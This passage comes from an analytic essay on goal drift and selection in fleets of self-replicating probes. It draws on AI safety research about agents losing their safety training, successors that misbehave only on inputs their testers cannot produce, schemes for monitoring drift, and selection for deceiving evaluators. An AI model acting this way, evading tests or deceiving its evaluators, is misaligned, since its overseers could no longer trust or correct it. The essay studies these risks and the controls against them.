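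Software agents can also drift without redesigning themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that they can lose their safety training as they learn, partly because they rely too much on past experience. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that an agent that behaves perfectly when first used may not continue to do so. *SEABench* (2026) tests whether ordinary adaptation, without an attacker, leads to unsafe behaviour later. One risk it considers is that an agent may turn a shortcut that worked once into a general habit. These agents have little in common with a mining probe, but their behaviour can change even when every stored bit is correct.

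### Can stored goals control successors?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept in the Forethought report that learning could change a machine's goals despite error correction, especially if the goals are closely tied to the rest of its thinking. The concepts that define a goal can also shift. For example, a rule against building more than ten probes depends on what counts as a probe, and a machine that had redesigned itself several times might no longer consider its own offspring probes.

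They propose keeping an unchanged copy of the original system and using it to check the others. The institution in charge could:

- restart the original to judge any new question, so that nothing it learned on earlier occasions could influence it
- give several copies the same evidence in different orders, and treat disagreement as a warning
- reset working systems often, and have copies that have learned less supervise those that must keep learning
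- test each successor before it takes over, using several testers if the successor is slightly more capable than any one of them

The tests could miss a successor that would misbehave only when it saw something the testers couldn't produce but it could recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. The report suggests supervising the successor whenever an unprecedented input appears, and examining its internal computations. An institution that was very afraid of drift could also stop investigating new ideas, but this would defeat much of the purpose of sending explorers.

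*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a scheme for measuring how much present-day software drifts between rounds of self-improvement, with alarm thresholds set from trial runs. In a long lineage of probes, the choice of which version to compare against would matter. If behaviour drifted by 0.1 per cent per generation, always in the same direction, comparing each daughter with its parent would never trigger a 1 per cent limit, whereas comparing it with the original would do so after about ten generations.

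Remmelt Ellen and other writers on AI safety argue that control of this kind must eventually fail. Their argument concerns machines that maintain themselves without people, as a probe fleet would, and it has three main premises:

- Parts wear out and the machines keep learning, so new variants continually arise in hardware and software.
- Each variant affects its surroundings in countless ways, and any effect that helps it persist or multiply will make it more common.
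- A controller can model only a small share of those effects.

They conclude that selection will act through the effects the controller misses. They think putting a single institution in charge doesn't help, because it too has many parts that need replacing.

The premises are plausible, but they don't prove the conclusion. A thermostat can control a room's temperature without modelling every draught, because it measures the result. Inspectors could likewise count a probe's daughters without knowing why there were too many. Suppose a rare variant leaves 1 + *s* times as many daughters as the original design, and inspectors restore a fraction *c* of those daughters to that design. The variant becomes rarer if

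(1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) < 1

With a 0.5 per cent advantage, restoring one daughter in 200 would be enough. But if the variant's harmful effect doesn't show up in anything the inspectors measure, *c* is zero and selection continues unopposed.

To prove that control must fail, Ellen's side would have to show that some harmful effects always escape measurement and that they spread within the fleet's lifetime. Ellen has not calculated the rates. Forethought's case also depends on unproven assumptions that designers can initially give a machine the intended goals, that the original system can judge machines that have learned things it hasn't, and that no rival is strong enough to disrupt the institution.

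Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies and armed forces to compete through their AI systems, and argues that selection among competing systems usually favours selfish ones. His proposed countermeasures include carefully designed motivations, limits on what the systems can do and institutions that encourage cooperation. A fleet of probes with one owner and one blueprint would start with less competition than he describes, but colonies free to redesign themselves could come to compete in a similar way.

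### Could intelligent probes resist selection?

An intelligent probe might try to protect its goals, since a successor with different goals would stop working towards them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) cites a 2016 proof by Everitt and colleagues that a perfectly rational agent would keep its goals even if it could rewrite itself. The paper then examines what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

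In their model, an agent gains between 0 and 1 unit of value per step and multiplies the value of each later step by another factor of *γ*, which is less than 1. The most it can expect is therefore 1/(1 − *γ*). An agent that makes perfect choices but has slightly wrong goals, with an error of up to *ε*, loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), however long it runs. If its goals are right but its choices can fall short of the best by *ε*, its loss by step *t* can reach

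*ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1)

until it has nothing left to lose. With *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.001, the most either agent can expect is 100 units. The one with slightly wrong goals loses at most 0.2 of a unit. The one that chooses imperfectly could lose everything after about 1,150 steps, because it discounts the future so heavily that a disastrous modification can look almost harmless in advance.

This is the worst case, and more patient agents deteriorate more slowly. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, so their result is a reason for probes to check one another instead of relying on their own judgement.

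Probes could detect weak selection by pooling their records. Suppose cycle times vary by about 10 per cent for harmless reasons, and a new setting shortens the cycle by 0.5 per cent. If the old and new settings were equally common, reports from about 3,200 probes of each type would be enough to detect the difference. At the density of stars near the Sun, those 6,400 probes would lie within 75 light years, so their reports would arrive in less than a tenth of a generation. The effect of a setting used at only three or four stars would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

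A dishonest probe might report false figures. Harris shows that if deceiving evaluators increases fitness beyond what real ability provides, evolution selects for both deception and ability, and suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. For probes, this might mean that neighbours count departing daughters with telescopes.

The colonies would also need to agree in advance on which changes to allow and how to respond to the rest. A probe 50,000 light years from home would wait 100,000 years for a ruling. Forethought favours interpreting complex goals centrally as far as communication delays permit, with several sources of interpretation to avoid a single point of failure. Across a galaxy, regional hubs could make the rulings. If the hubs were 1,000 light years apart in a square grid, no probe would wait more than about 1,400 years for an answer, but the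 hubs would have to compare their rulings to keep them consistent.

Enforcing the rulings would use material that a probe could otherwise have used to build daughters, so selection would favour colonies that left enforcement to others. Contributing colonies could refuse to send replacement blueprints to those that didn't contribute, but this would deter only colonies that expected to need one.
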